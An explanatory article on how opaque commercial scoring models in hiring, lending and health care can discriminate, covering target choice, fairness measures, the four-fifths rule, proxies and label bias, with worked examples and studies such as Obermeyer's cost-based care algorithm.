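# Bias and hidden assumptions in opaque commercial AI, and what explanation methods can reveal

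## What an opaque decision model is and what counts as discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination is unfair or unlawful treatment that results when an organisation relies on a computer model to make decisions about people. Companies use such models to decide whom to interview, what interest rate to charge, who sees an advert, which worker gets a shift and which patient a nurse calls first. Most of these models use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, so nobody writes the decision rule by hand.

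A model is opaque when the reasons for its output are unavailable to the people affected. Opacity makes discrimination harder to detect. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that people who cannot find out why a system made a decision will struggle to judge whether their racial origin played a part. Race, sex, age and disability are protected traits, meaning characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination.

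### One application, from form to decision

Suppose an insurer is hiring claims handlers and buys a scoring model because it receives more applications than its recruiters can read. The model receives each application as a row of numbers, called inputs. Commercial systems may use hundreds of inputs, but this simplified one uses three: years of experience, whether the applicant holds an industry certificate, and whether the CV shows a gap of more than six months between jobs.

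The model also needs a target, which is the measurable quantity it predicts. Somebody has to choose a quantity in the company's records to stand for "a good employee". Zuiderveen Borgesius asks whether a good employee is the one who sells the most or the one who is never late for work. The insurer's target is whether a manager rated the person "good" after one year.

Training comes next. The vendor collects the files of several thousand past employees, each with its inputs and the rating that followed. A program starts with arbitrary weights for the inputs, compares the resulting predictions with the real ratings, adjusts the weights to shrink the errors, and repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. Say it ends with this formula:

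z = −1.0 + 0.3 × (years of experience) + 0.8 × (certificate) − 0.5 × (employment gap)

A standard function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns z into a score between 0 and 1, which the insurer reads as the chance of a good rating. An applicant with four years of experience, a certificate and an employment gap has a z of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. Without the gap, z would be 1.0 and the score 0.73. The weight of −0.5 reflects a correlation between employment gaps and fewer good ratings among otherwise similar past employees, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

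The insurer turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold of 0.65 and interviewing everyone above it, so this applicant misses the interview because of the gap. The threshold is a business choice that usually depends on how many interviews the company can afford. The vendor may have chosen the target and the inputs long before the insurer signed the contract.

The insurer could let the software send the rejection, or it could show the score to a recruiter who has the final say. These options can differ less than they appear to, so a recruiter's involvement is weak evidence that a human made the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes "automation bias", the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice, and cites a warning that people without the time, context or skills to judge a case may rubber-stamp what the software has prepared. Following the score also lets a recruiter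 shift some of the responsibility.

### Why the applicant cannot find out

The rejected applicant could work out the reason in a minute if they had the formula. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), sociologist of technology Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity: company secrecy, lack of expertise, and the complexity of the model.

The obstacle here is secrecy. The vendor treats the weights as a trade secret and may also fear that applicants who knew them would tailor their CVs. Disclosure to the public, or to an auditor bound to confidentiality, would remove this obstacle. The applicant needs the weights that training produced, the threshold, and the inputs the system recorded for that application, because the code of the training program would not explain the rejection.

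Even after a company discloses its model, people may lack the expertise to understand it. Many people could not read the formula above, and far fewer could read the software around it. Education helps in the long run, but the quicker remedy for a particular applicant is someone who can read the material for them, such as a regulator, a union's statistician or an expert witness.

A model can also be opaque because it is too complex for even experts to understand. Each weight in the insurer's formula has a meaning that fits in a sentence. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and the effect of one weight depends on the values of a great many others. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to respond in text, can have billions of weights. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that even the expert will typically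 not know how a machine-learning system identified a particular pattern, or even what the pattern is. Publishing the weights of such a model is therefore not enough to explain its decisions. Either the company has to build a simpler model, or someone has to find a method that recovers at least part of the complicated model's reasoning.

These causes often occur together, and it helps to identify which one prevents a given question from being answered. A vendor with a very complex model can still disclose what it trained the model to predict, which inputs it used and where the threshold lies, so complexity does not explain why a vendor would withhold those facts.

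Müller also reports an objection from Zerilli and colleagues that people demand a level of explanation from machines that human decision-makers often fail to reach. Recruiters do give vague or mistaken reasons. But a scoring model like the insurer's returns the same score for the same inputs every time, so an investigator can change one input and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a recruiter's judgement. The objection is a fair reason not to demand perfect explanations from companies, but a poor reason not to ask them for access to their models.

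### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias means that errors lean systematically in one direction instead of cancelling out. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too many is biased in this sense, but this is not unfair to anyone. In ordinary speech, bias is a kind of unfairness. In Müller's account, it occurs when someone makes an unfair judgement under the influence of a characteristic that is irrelevant to the matter.

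Statistical bias and unfairness can each occur without the other. If the insurer's model overstates every applicant's chance of success by five points, it is statistically biased, but the order of the applicants stays the same and nobody loses a place to anybody else. If managers rate employees with foreign accents lower than their work deserves, and the model predicts those ratings perfectly, it has no statistical bias measured against its target. It is still unfair, because it passes the managers' prejudice on to the next set of applicants.

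Measurement can establish that decisions shift against a group, but whether the shift is unfair also depends on which characteristics ought to count. A hiring process is meant to sort people to some extent, so Zuiderveen Borgesius reserves "discrimination" for objectionable or illegal distinctions and calls neutral ones "differentiation". He adds that differentiation can be unfair and still fall outside the law, for instance when a system sorts people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected trait.

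### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US anti-discrimination law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The insurer's formula would do this if it contained a term that subtracted 0.5 for women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

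The employment gap shows how disparate impact can arise even though the insurer's formula has no term for sex. Suppose 40% of the women who apply have a gap in their CV, perhaps because they took time out to raise children, and only 10% of the men do. Suppose also that, for both sexes, 65% of applicants without a gap pass the threshold and 15% of applicants with one do. Then 60% of the men pass (0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 15%), and 45% of the women do (0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 15%).

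A difference of this kind is only the first step in a legal argument. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the person bringing the case must first show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.

The method for proving this has long come from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and other federal agencies adopted. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it or meets certain other conditions. One way to validate a procedure is to show with data that it predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of job performance.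 For the insurer, such a study would need to show that low scorers handle claims worse. If the study measures performance by the managers' ratings, it can be no sounder than those ratings.

Even when a procedure has been validated, the Guidelines direct the employer to use the one with the lesser adverse impact if two procedures are about equally valid. The insurer would therefore have to ask whether a model without the employment gap predicts nearly as well. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may apply to selection tools that use AI. The commission voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, but liability for disparate impact remains in the statute.

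### Measuring a gap between groups

Computer scientists have written several definitions of equal treatment between groups as formulas. Let A stand for the group, R for the score, C for the decision and Y for what would actually happen, in this case whether the applicant would earn a good rating. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto present three measures:

- Equal selection rates: every group gets favourable decisions at the same rate, so P(C = 1 | A) does not vary with A.
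- Equal error rates: among people with the same actual outcome, the model is wrong equally often in every group, so P(C | Y, A) does not vary with A.
- Equal meaning of a score: people with the same score do equally well whatever their group, so P(Y = 1 | R, A) does not vary with A.

Each measure has a limitation. A company can equalise selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, according to the Toronto slides. An employer often can't calculate error rates, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. A score can mean the same thing in every group even when errors are more common in one of them. In an example from a 2026 lecture at the University of Toronto, a flag was right 80% of the time in both groups, but the model wrongly flagged 25% of the innocent people in one group and 18% in the other.

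The four-fifths rule, the best-known test in US employment law, is a loose version of equal selection rates. It compares groups by the selection-rate ratio, one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. At the insurer, 60% of men and 45% of women pass, so the ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75. Because this is below 0.8, federal agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact under the Guidelines.

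The EEOC allows exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply, and 12 men and 9 women pass. If one more woman passed, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's would rise from 0.75 to 0.83, which would change the verdict. The Guidelines therefore allow a large difference to be excused when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Now suppose 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply, and 60% of the men and 57% of the women pass. The ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold, but 1,500 fewer women pass, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Such a difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

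The ratio also depends on the threshold. Imagine that men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the women's curve a little lower, so that one threshold passes 60% of men and 45% of women. Moving the threshold changes the result without any change to the model:

| Threshold | Men who pass | Women who pass | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Middle | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
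| High | 10% | 5% | 0.48 |

The same model can pass the four-fifths rule at a company that screens out only a few applicants and fail it at one that interviews only the top tenth. A vendor's statement that its model "passes the four-fifths rule" therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the threshold and describes the pool of applicants.

A finding of adverse impact also depends on which part of the hiring process is measured. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" approach, agencies look first at the whole selection process. If it shows no adverse impact overall, they usually do not expect the employer to examine each component. A scoring model that disproportionately screens out women could therefore escape attention if later interviews favoured the remaining women enough to even out the totals, although this would not help the women the model had rejected.

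### A gap between groups and a gap between identical applicants

Selection rates are compared across real groups, whose members differ in many ways at once. In a matched test, an auditor submits two cases that differ in only one trait and compares the decisions. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model.

An investigator who submits the same application to the insurer's model twice, once for a man and once for a woman, will get the same score both times because the formula has no term for sex. The matched test therefore shows no difference in treatment, although the selection-rate ratio is 0.75.

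The reverse can happen too. Suppose a rival insurer's model does penalize women. Among strong applicants, it passes 80% of the men and 70% of the women. Among weaker applicants, it passes 40% of the men and 20% of the women. If half of the men who apply are strong and 80% of the women are, then 60% of each sex passes overall. The selection-rate ratio is 1.0, although a matched test would expose a penalty for being a woman.

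If a model decides differently for applicants who are identical except for a protected trait, that is evidence of disparate treatment, because only the trait can explain the difference. A difference in outcomes between groups is evidence of disparate impact, but it doesn't show which input is responsible or whether the employer can justify using it. The rival insurer therefore has to stop its model from responding to sex. The first insurer's model doesn't respond to sex, so that insurer has to justify using the employment gap as an input or drop it.

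The two findings also require different access. An outsider only needs to submit applications and see the answers to run a matched test. Calculating selection rates requires records of who applied, which group each applicant belonged to and who was selected, and usually only the employer or its vendor has those records.

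## How the choice of what to predict carries a view of the world

The insurer's model predicts managers' ratings because no record directly measures how well people handle claims. Clinics want to find the patients in greatest need and banks want reliable borrowers, but their databases don't record need or reliability either. Choosing a target therefore requires an assumption about how the recorded quantity relates to the one the company cares about.

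In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms attributed to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct, meaning the quantity of interest, and the record that stands for it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so the target includes false arrests and leaves out every crime that led to no arrest. Police attention also affects who has an arrest record. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), policing tends to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

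Many US school districts use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for good teaching. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's skill is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the scores must have reflected something else.

A target can also be recorded accurately and still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose the insurer had defined a good employee as one who is rarely late. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition counts against them even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects. The company would have decided that punctuality matters more than those other qualities, which is a value judgement that more data could not settle.

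### Three spaces and two worldviews

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built a mathematical framework for the beliefs behind such choices. It uses three "spaces", each a collection of people or outcomes with a distance that measures how different any two of them are.

- The construct space contains people as they really are, in the respects that ought to matter for the decision.
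- The observed space contains the same people as the records describe them.
- The decision space contains the outcomes, such as a score or a yes or no.

A model only maps the data it is given (the observed space) to decisions (the decision space). Whether those decisions are fair also depends on how the data were derived from the characteristics they are meant to measure (the construct space), and nobody can observe that step.

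Friedler and colleagues were mostly concerned with inputs, such as years of experience as a measure of how well someone knows a job. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, apply the framework to the target. They write Y′ for the true outcome, such as success as a university student, and Y for the recorded one, such as graduation within six years.

The gap between the construct space and the observed space has a measure called distortion. Let d(p, q) be the true difference between two people, and let f be the process that turns a person into a record, so that d̂(f(p), f(q)) is the difference between their records. The distortion ρ is the smallest number for which this holds for every pair:

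|d(p, q) − d̂(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ

The gap between any two people in the records differs from the real gap by at most ρ. If two claims handlers are equally good and their managers rate one at 80 and the other at 65, the distortion is at least 15. If a strict manager takes ten points off everybody, the differences stay the same and the distortion is zero.

"What you see is what you get" is the belief that this distortion is at most ε, a very small number such as 0.01. Yeom and Tschantz simplify this belief to Y′ = Y. "We're all equal" is the belief that all groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space, meaning that W(G₁, G₂) < ε for any two groups. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one group's distribution into the other's.

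Both beliefs can be true together if the records show hardly any difference between groups, but they conflict when the records do show one. An admissions office that sees a gap in test scores can read it as a gap in ability or as a product of the test. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the SAT, a US college entrance test, which found that its verbal questions function differently for African-American students. They use the term "structural bias" for cases where the recording process distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them.

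### A clinic that admits patients by cost

Suppose a clinic offers a programme of extra care. Need is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both group A and group B, so "we're all equal" is true here. The clinic can see patients' costs but not their need. A patient in group A costs 100 a year for each point of need, and a patient in group B only 70, perhaps because group B lives further from the hospital and goes less often. The clinic predicts costs perfectly and admits everyone with a predicted cost of 6,000 or more.

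A patient in group A reaches a cost of 6,000 at a need of 60, so the clinic admits 40% of the group. A patient in group B has to reach a need of 6,000 / 70 = 85.7, and only about 14% of the group are that ill. The selection-rate ratio is 0.36. Of two patients with a need of 80, the one from group A costs 8,000 and gets a place, while the one from group B costs 5,600 and doesn't. If 100 in cost counts as one point, the distortion is 30, because two equally ill patients with a need of 100, one from each group, have costs 30 points apart.

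An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would find no errors in either group. Yet among patients with a need of 60 or more, the clinic admits everyone in group A and about 36% in group B.

The clinic could correct this without adding places. If the groups are the same size, it has room for 27% of all patients, and admitting everyone whose need is above 73 would fill those places with 27% of each group. To do this, the clinic would have to find some record of need and predict that instead of cost. It could also keep predicting cost and set separate thresholds of about 7,290 for group A and 5,100 for group B, but it would then be treating patients differently because of their group.

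### Why the fairness measures conflict

A company doesn't know the true distribution and has only its records. Suppose the insurer's records show good ratings for 50 out of 100 people in group A and 30 out of 100 in group B. A model that predicted every rating correctly would have equal error rates of zero in both groups, but it would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

To select 40 from each group, the insurer would have to reject at least 10 people in group A who would have earned a good rating, and accept at least 10 in group B who would not. If it made only those errors, the selection rates would be equal but the error rates would differ. The insurer would wrongly reject 20% of the applicants in group A who would have earned a good rating and none in group B, and wrongly accept 14% of the applicants in group B who would not have earned one and none in group A.

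Imperfect models run into the same problem. Let p be the share of a group with good ratings, t the share of those people whom the model selects, and f the share of the others whom it selects. The group's selection rate is

t × p + f × (1 − p)

Equal error rates mean that t and f are the same in both groups. The difference between the groups' selection rates is then (t − f) × (p_A − p_B). This is zero only if the recorded rates are the same or t equals f. A model with t equal to f is useless because it selects good and bad performers equally often. With t at 80% and f at 20%, the insurer selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B.

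That model also fails the test of equal meaning, since 80% of the people it selects from group A would earn a good rating, compared with 63% of those from group B. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) describes the general result that a model can satisfy only one of the three measures, except in highly constrained cases.

So somebody has to choose, and Yeom and Tschantz show how the choice depends on a worldview. They start from a concern they call disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between groups in the model's decisions is larger than the true gap. For yes-or-no decisions, that means:

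|selection rate of A − selection rate of B| > |true rate of A − true rate of B|

They then set two conditions for matching a measure to a worldview. Any model that passes the measure must be free of amplification, and a perfectly accurate model must be able to pass it.

| Measure | If the records are accurate | If the groups are truly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | No amplification, but the model must lose accuracy | Fits |
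| Equal error rates | Fits | Amplification is possible |
| Equal meaning of a score | Amplification is possible | Amplification is possible |

The insurer's figures illustrate both mismatches. If 50% and 30% are the true rates, then by Yeom and Tschantz's formula, a model with equal selection rates can be at most 1 − ½ × 0.2, or 90%, accurate. The 40-and-40 selection above reaches that limit, with ten mistakes per hundred people in each group. If the groups are instead equal and managers have underrated group B, a model that reproduces the ratings perfectly will pass the test of equal error rates but show a 20-point gap that doesn't exist.

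The appropriate worldview can also change with the question. In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) looked at systems that predict which students will struggle, so that a university can offer help. They accept that grading is biased but still adopt the "what you see is what you get" worldview, because a student's final average follows from earlier grades whether or not those grades were fair. They therefore recommend equal error rates. Their reasoning works for a university that wants to know who will miss the average it requires for a master's programme, but it would be much less convincing from an employer who treats the same average as a measure of ability.

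### The care programme that ranked patients by cost

A commercial model in American health care made the same mistake as the clinic. Health systems used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra appointments and time with nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) obtained the model's inputs, target and scores, along with data on the patients' later health. Outside auditors seldom get such access.

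The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

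The bias came from the model's target, which was cost. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but they took these from earlier research and did not test them.

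A simulation estimated the effect on admissions by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the disparity and is not a target that a working model has to reach.

Doctors had a say in enrolment but did little to correct the under-representation of Black patients. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

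### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models all excluded race and differed only in their target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
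| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found patients who were both expensive and ill, and a developer could defend any of the targets. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, and cost was the usual target across the industry. But the evidence shows that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower costs in general. A model trained on cost ranks patients by their likely cost to the health system, and one trained on illness ranks them by how sick they are. Statistics can show who gains and loses under each target, but the health system has to decide what the programme is for.

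The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

On 25 October 2019, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about Impact Pro, the model its Optum business had developed. They told the company to show that the model did not discriminate by race or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They also called the discriminatory results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for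 racial bias*.

An illness count still includes only the illnesses that were recorded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that poor care and barriers to access leave illnesses undiagnosed. If that happened more often to Black patients at this hospital, the count understated their need and the real disparity was larger than the study found. Researchers can also evaluate a model against more than one target. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of considering the number of chronic illnesses and the cost of care side by side.

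A better target does not remove every bias either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works through a simple case in which evaluators shift their ratings according to sex alone. Suppose managers add 5 points to every man's rating and take 5 from every woman's, so equal work earns ratings 10 points apart. Suppose also that, given the model's inputs, an application has a 30% probability of coming from a man, and that rewriting it to look male raises this to 70%. The biased ratings then add 10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4 points to the model's preference for the male version. Accurate ratings would remove those 4 points, but the model could still prefer one version, for example if the sexes differed in average performance and proxies in the application revealed the applicant's sex.

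### The objection that "we're all equal" is also unproved

A company could fairly reply that its critics are replacing one unproved belief with another, since nobody can inspect the construct space to show that the groups are equal there. Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unlikely to hold in practice. In the hospital study, "we're all equal" was wrong as a description of health, since Black patients had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 1.2. Equal selection rates would have given Black patients about 12% of the automatic places, in line with their share of the sample, which is less than the 17.7% they had under the biased model.

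However, the objection doesn't show that the records are accurate. A company that trains a model on managers' ratings and then measures its errors against those same ratings is assuming that the ratings are accurate, and it should provide evidence for that assumption too.

Such evidence can often be obtained. Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measurement agrees with other sound measurements of the same construct, whether it predicts what the construct ought to predict, and whether it also picks up something it shouldn't. Obermeyer and colleagues measured health in another way, rather than assuming that Black and White patients were equally healthy, and found that equal predicted costs did not mean equal health. The insurer could ask experienced staff to assess a sample of claims files with the handlers' names removed, then compare the results with the managers' ratings. However,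 the second measurement must not share the flaw of the first. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores built on arrests, but that would not be evidence that arrests are a good record of crime.

The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that practitioners are most familiar with checking whether a score predicts external criteria. It urges them to also consider other kinds of validity, including the consequences of using the score.

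The evidence may show that a recorded gap is partly real. Yeom and Tschantz represent the fraction that reflects a true difference with a number α between 0 and 1. They then allow selection rates to differ by at most α times the recorded gap. With the insurer's gap of 20 points and an α of 0.5, selection rates could differ by up to 10 points. Dunkelau and Duong note that α has to be estimated through social research and public debate, so people who disagree about the groups will also disagree about α.

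"We're all equal" has a second meaning, which evidence about present ability cannot refute. Friedler and colleagues explain that someone may accept that groups differ today and still want a decision to treat them as equal, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Hertweck and colleagues add people's potential at birth to the framework to account for this view. They call the gap between that potential and the ability a person develops "life's bias", and the gap between that ability and the record of it "measurement bias".

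They illustrate the distinction with an example in which women have worse repayment records than men. The records may be misleading because lenders gave men more time to pay, even though women are equally reliable. Or the records may be accurate because women are more often single parents and find repayment harder. A bank can correct the first problem by measuring repayment better. In the second case better measurement won't help, and the bank has to decide whether those borrowers should bear the consequences of their circumstances.

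Theories of justice disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people are not responsible. The philosopher John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect natural talent, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that institutions give the least advantaged the best prospects possible. Hertweck and colleagues also mention the view that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if those children end up ahead. They conclude that deciding whether a difference is just does not always settle whether selection rates should be equal.

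A company that adjusts its model will have to defend these assumptions to the people who lose out. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines an employer that changes its model because it favoured men. A man who misses an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that such conflicts come from unstated moral and empirical assumptions. The man has a strong complaint if applications describe men's and women's abilities equally well, and a much weaker one if they understate what the women can do. To answer him, the employer must say which of these it believes and on what evidence.

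## How a model discriminates without being told race or sex

The insurer's formula has no term for sex, yet it passes 60% of men and 45% of women. A model can discriminate without race or sex among its inputs because its training examples contain prejudiced decisions, because the data describe one group poorly, or because some inputs are proxies, meaning they carry information about a protected trait. These causes often combine, and training the model to predict a better target removes only some of them.

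### Copying past decisions

In the 1980s, a British medical school received far more applications than it had places, so it developed a computer program to help sort them. The program learned from earlier years' admission files which characteristics were associated with admission. Because it was trained to predict the selectors' own decisions, it also learned their prejudices, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the British Medical Journal's comment that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

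In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student-loan company Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest designed one model partly or wholly to replicate its earlier lending decisions. The office also alleges that until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override a model's recommendation on approval or price, with no written policy on when to do so, and that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without a trial.

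A company that checks only a model's overall accuracy can miss discrimination. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications from a richer and a poorer group. In most scenarios they raised the richer group's qualification scores by 40% to 60% and cut the poorer group's by the same percentage. Models trained on the resulting decisions did well overall but considerably worse for the poorer group. Even when the researchers left the scores unchanged and made the groups equally large, the model missed more of the qualified applicants in the poorer group.

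### Too little data, or worse data, about a group

Training reduces the total error across all cases, so a small group has little influence on the weights. Suppose 950 of the insurer's 1,000 past employees were men, and that employment gaps were associated with poor ratings among the men but not among the women. Training would produce a weight for gaps that fits the men, and women with gaps would get scores that are too low.

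Underrepresentation in training data may have a smaller effect than people often assume. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested models trained with 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group removed, using test data that still included the group. It measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model identified. In a model predicting who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women stayed at 8 or 9 percentage points until all women were removed from the training data, when it rose to 21. In five of the eight comparisons, even complete removal made no significant difference.

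A likely explanation is that the inputs in those datasets relate to the target in much the same way for both groups, so a model trained on one group works tolerably for the other. That would not be true of the insurer's employment gap. The test data also kept the original records' labels, so the experiment could not detect prejudice already in them.

More data will not help if an input is less accurate for one group. Suppose half the borrowers in each of two groups are reliable, and a lender approves everyone whose credit file carries a "good payer" flag. The flag is correct for 90% of group A but only 70% of group B, perhaps because more people in group B pay rent that never appears in a credit file. Half of each group has the flag, so the selection-rate ratio is 1.0. But the lender turns away 30% of the reliable borrowers in group B and only 10% of those in group A.

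Now suppose the lender requires a predicted chance of repayment of at least 75%. Across both groups, 80% of flagged applicants are reliable, so a model with no information about the group approves them all. If the model's other inputs reveal the group, it can predict 90% for flagged applicants in group A and 70% for those in group B. Both predictions are correct, and the lender rejects every flagged applicant in group B.

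### Why deleting the protected trait rarely helps

Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in district X. A lender's model approves 60% of applicants who live in the district and 30% of those who live elsewhere, whatever their group. The approval rates are then:

- Group A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%
- Group B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

The selection-rate ratio is 36 / 54 = 0.67, well below four-fifths, although the model has no input for the group.

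The lender could delete the district as well, but other inputs may carry the same information. Suppose the groups are equally large and the application contains three clues, such as the district, the college and the type of bank account. Each clue appears for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, independently of the others. An applicant known to have one clue has odds of 4 to 1 of belonging to group A, or a probability of 80%. Each further clue multiplies the odds by four, so two clues raise the probability to 94% and three to 98.5%. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) uses "simple proxy" for a single input that reveals the trait and "complex proxy" for a set of inputs that reveal it together.

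Sometimes a combination of features is enough to determine a person's race or sex. In a credit example from *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025), no woman in the data is both single and applying for a loan to buy a car. A rule about single people who want car loans would therefore apply only to men, without mentioning sex.

Researchers can measure how much the inputs reveal about a protected trait by training a second model to predict the trait from them. A common measure of its success is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* combines this measurement with an experiment that simulated prejudice in the records by relabelling some of the disadvantaged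 group's positive cases as negative before training. The table gives the resulting gaps, in percentage points, in the share of positive cases identified.

| Prediction and trait | AUC for the trait | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% relabelled | Gap with all relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness in chest images, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| No reoffending, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
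| Employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

If the inputs reveal sex, a model can learn to apply the false labels to women while its predictions for men stay almost unchanged. When race is hard to infer from the inputs, the false labels lower the predictions for both groups, and the gap between them hardly grows. Removing the most revealing inputs also weakened the effect of the false labels.

The experiment explains why a model would rely on proxies. If managers rate women lower than men for equal work, a model that can tell women from men will predict those ratings better, so training will favour inputs that correlate with sex.

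A model does not necessarily use what its inputs reveal about a trait such as gender. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers removed gender and every other demographic input, and a model could still reconstruct gender from the financial inputs. They found information about gender in the inputs that most influenced the score, including credit limit and repayment history. But repayment history also helps predict repayment, so a further test is needed to find out how much of its influence comes from gender.

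Such tests are harder when a company deletes the trait from its records. Lenders rarely have applicants' race on file, and according to Sharma they often estimate it from surnames and addresses when they check for disparities. Errors in these estimates tend to make a strong proxy look weaker than it is.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example of discrimination through proxies is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, covering some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

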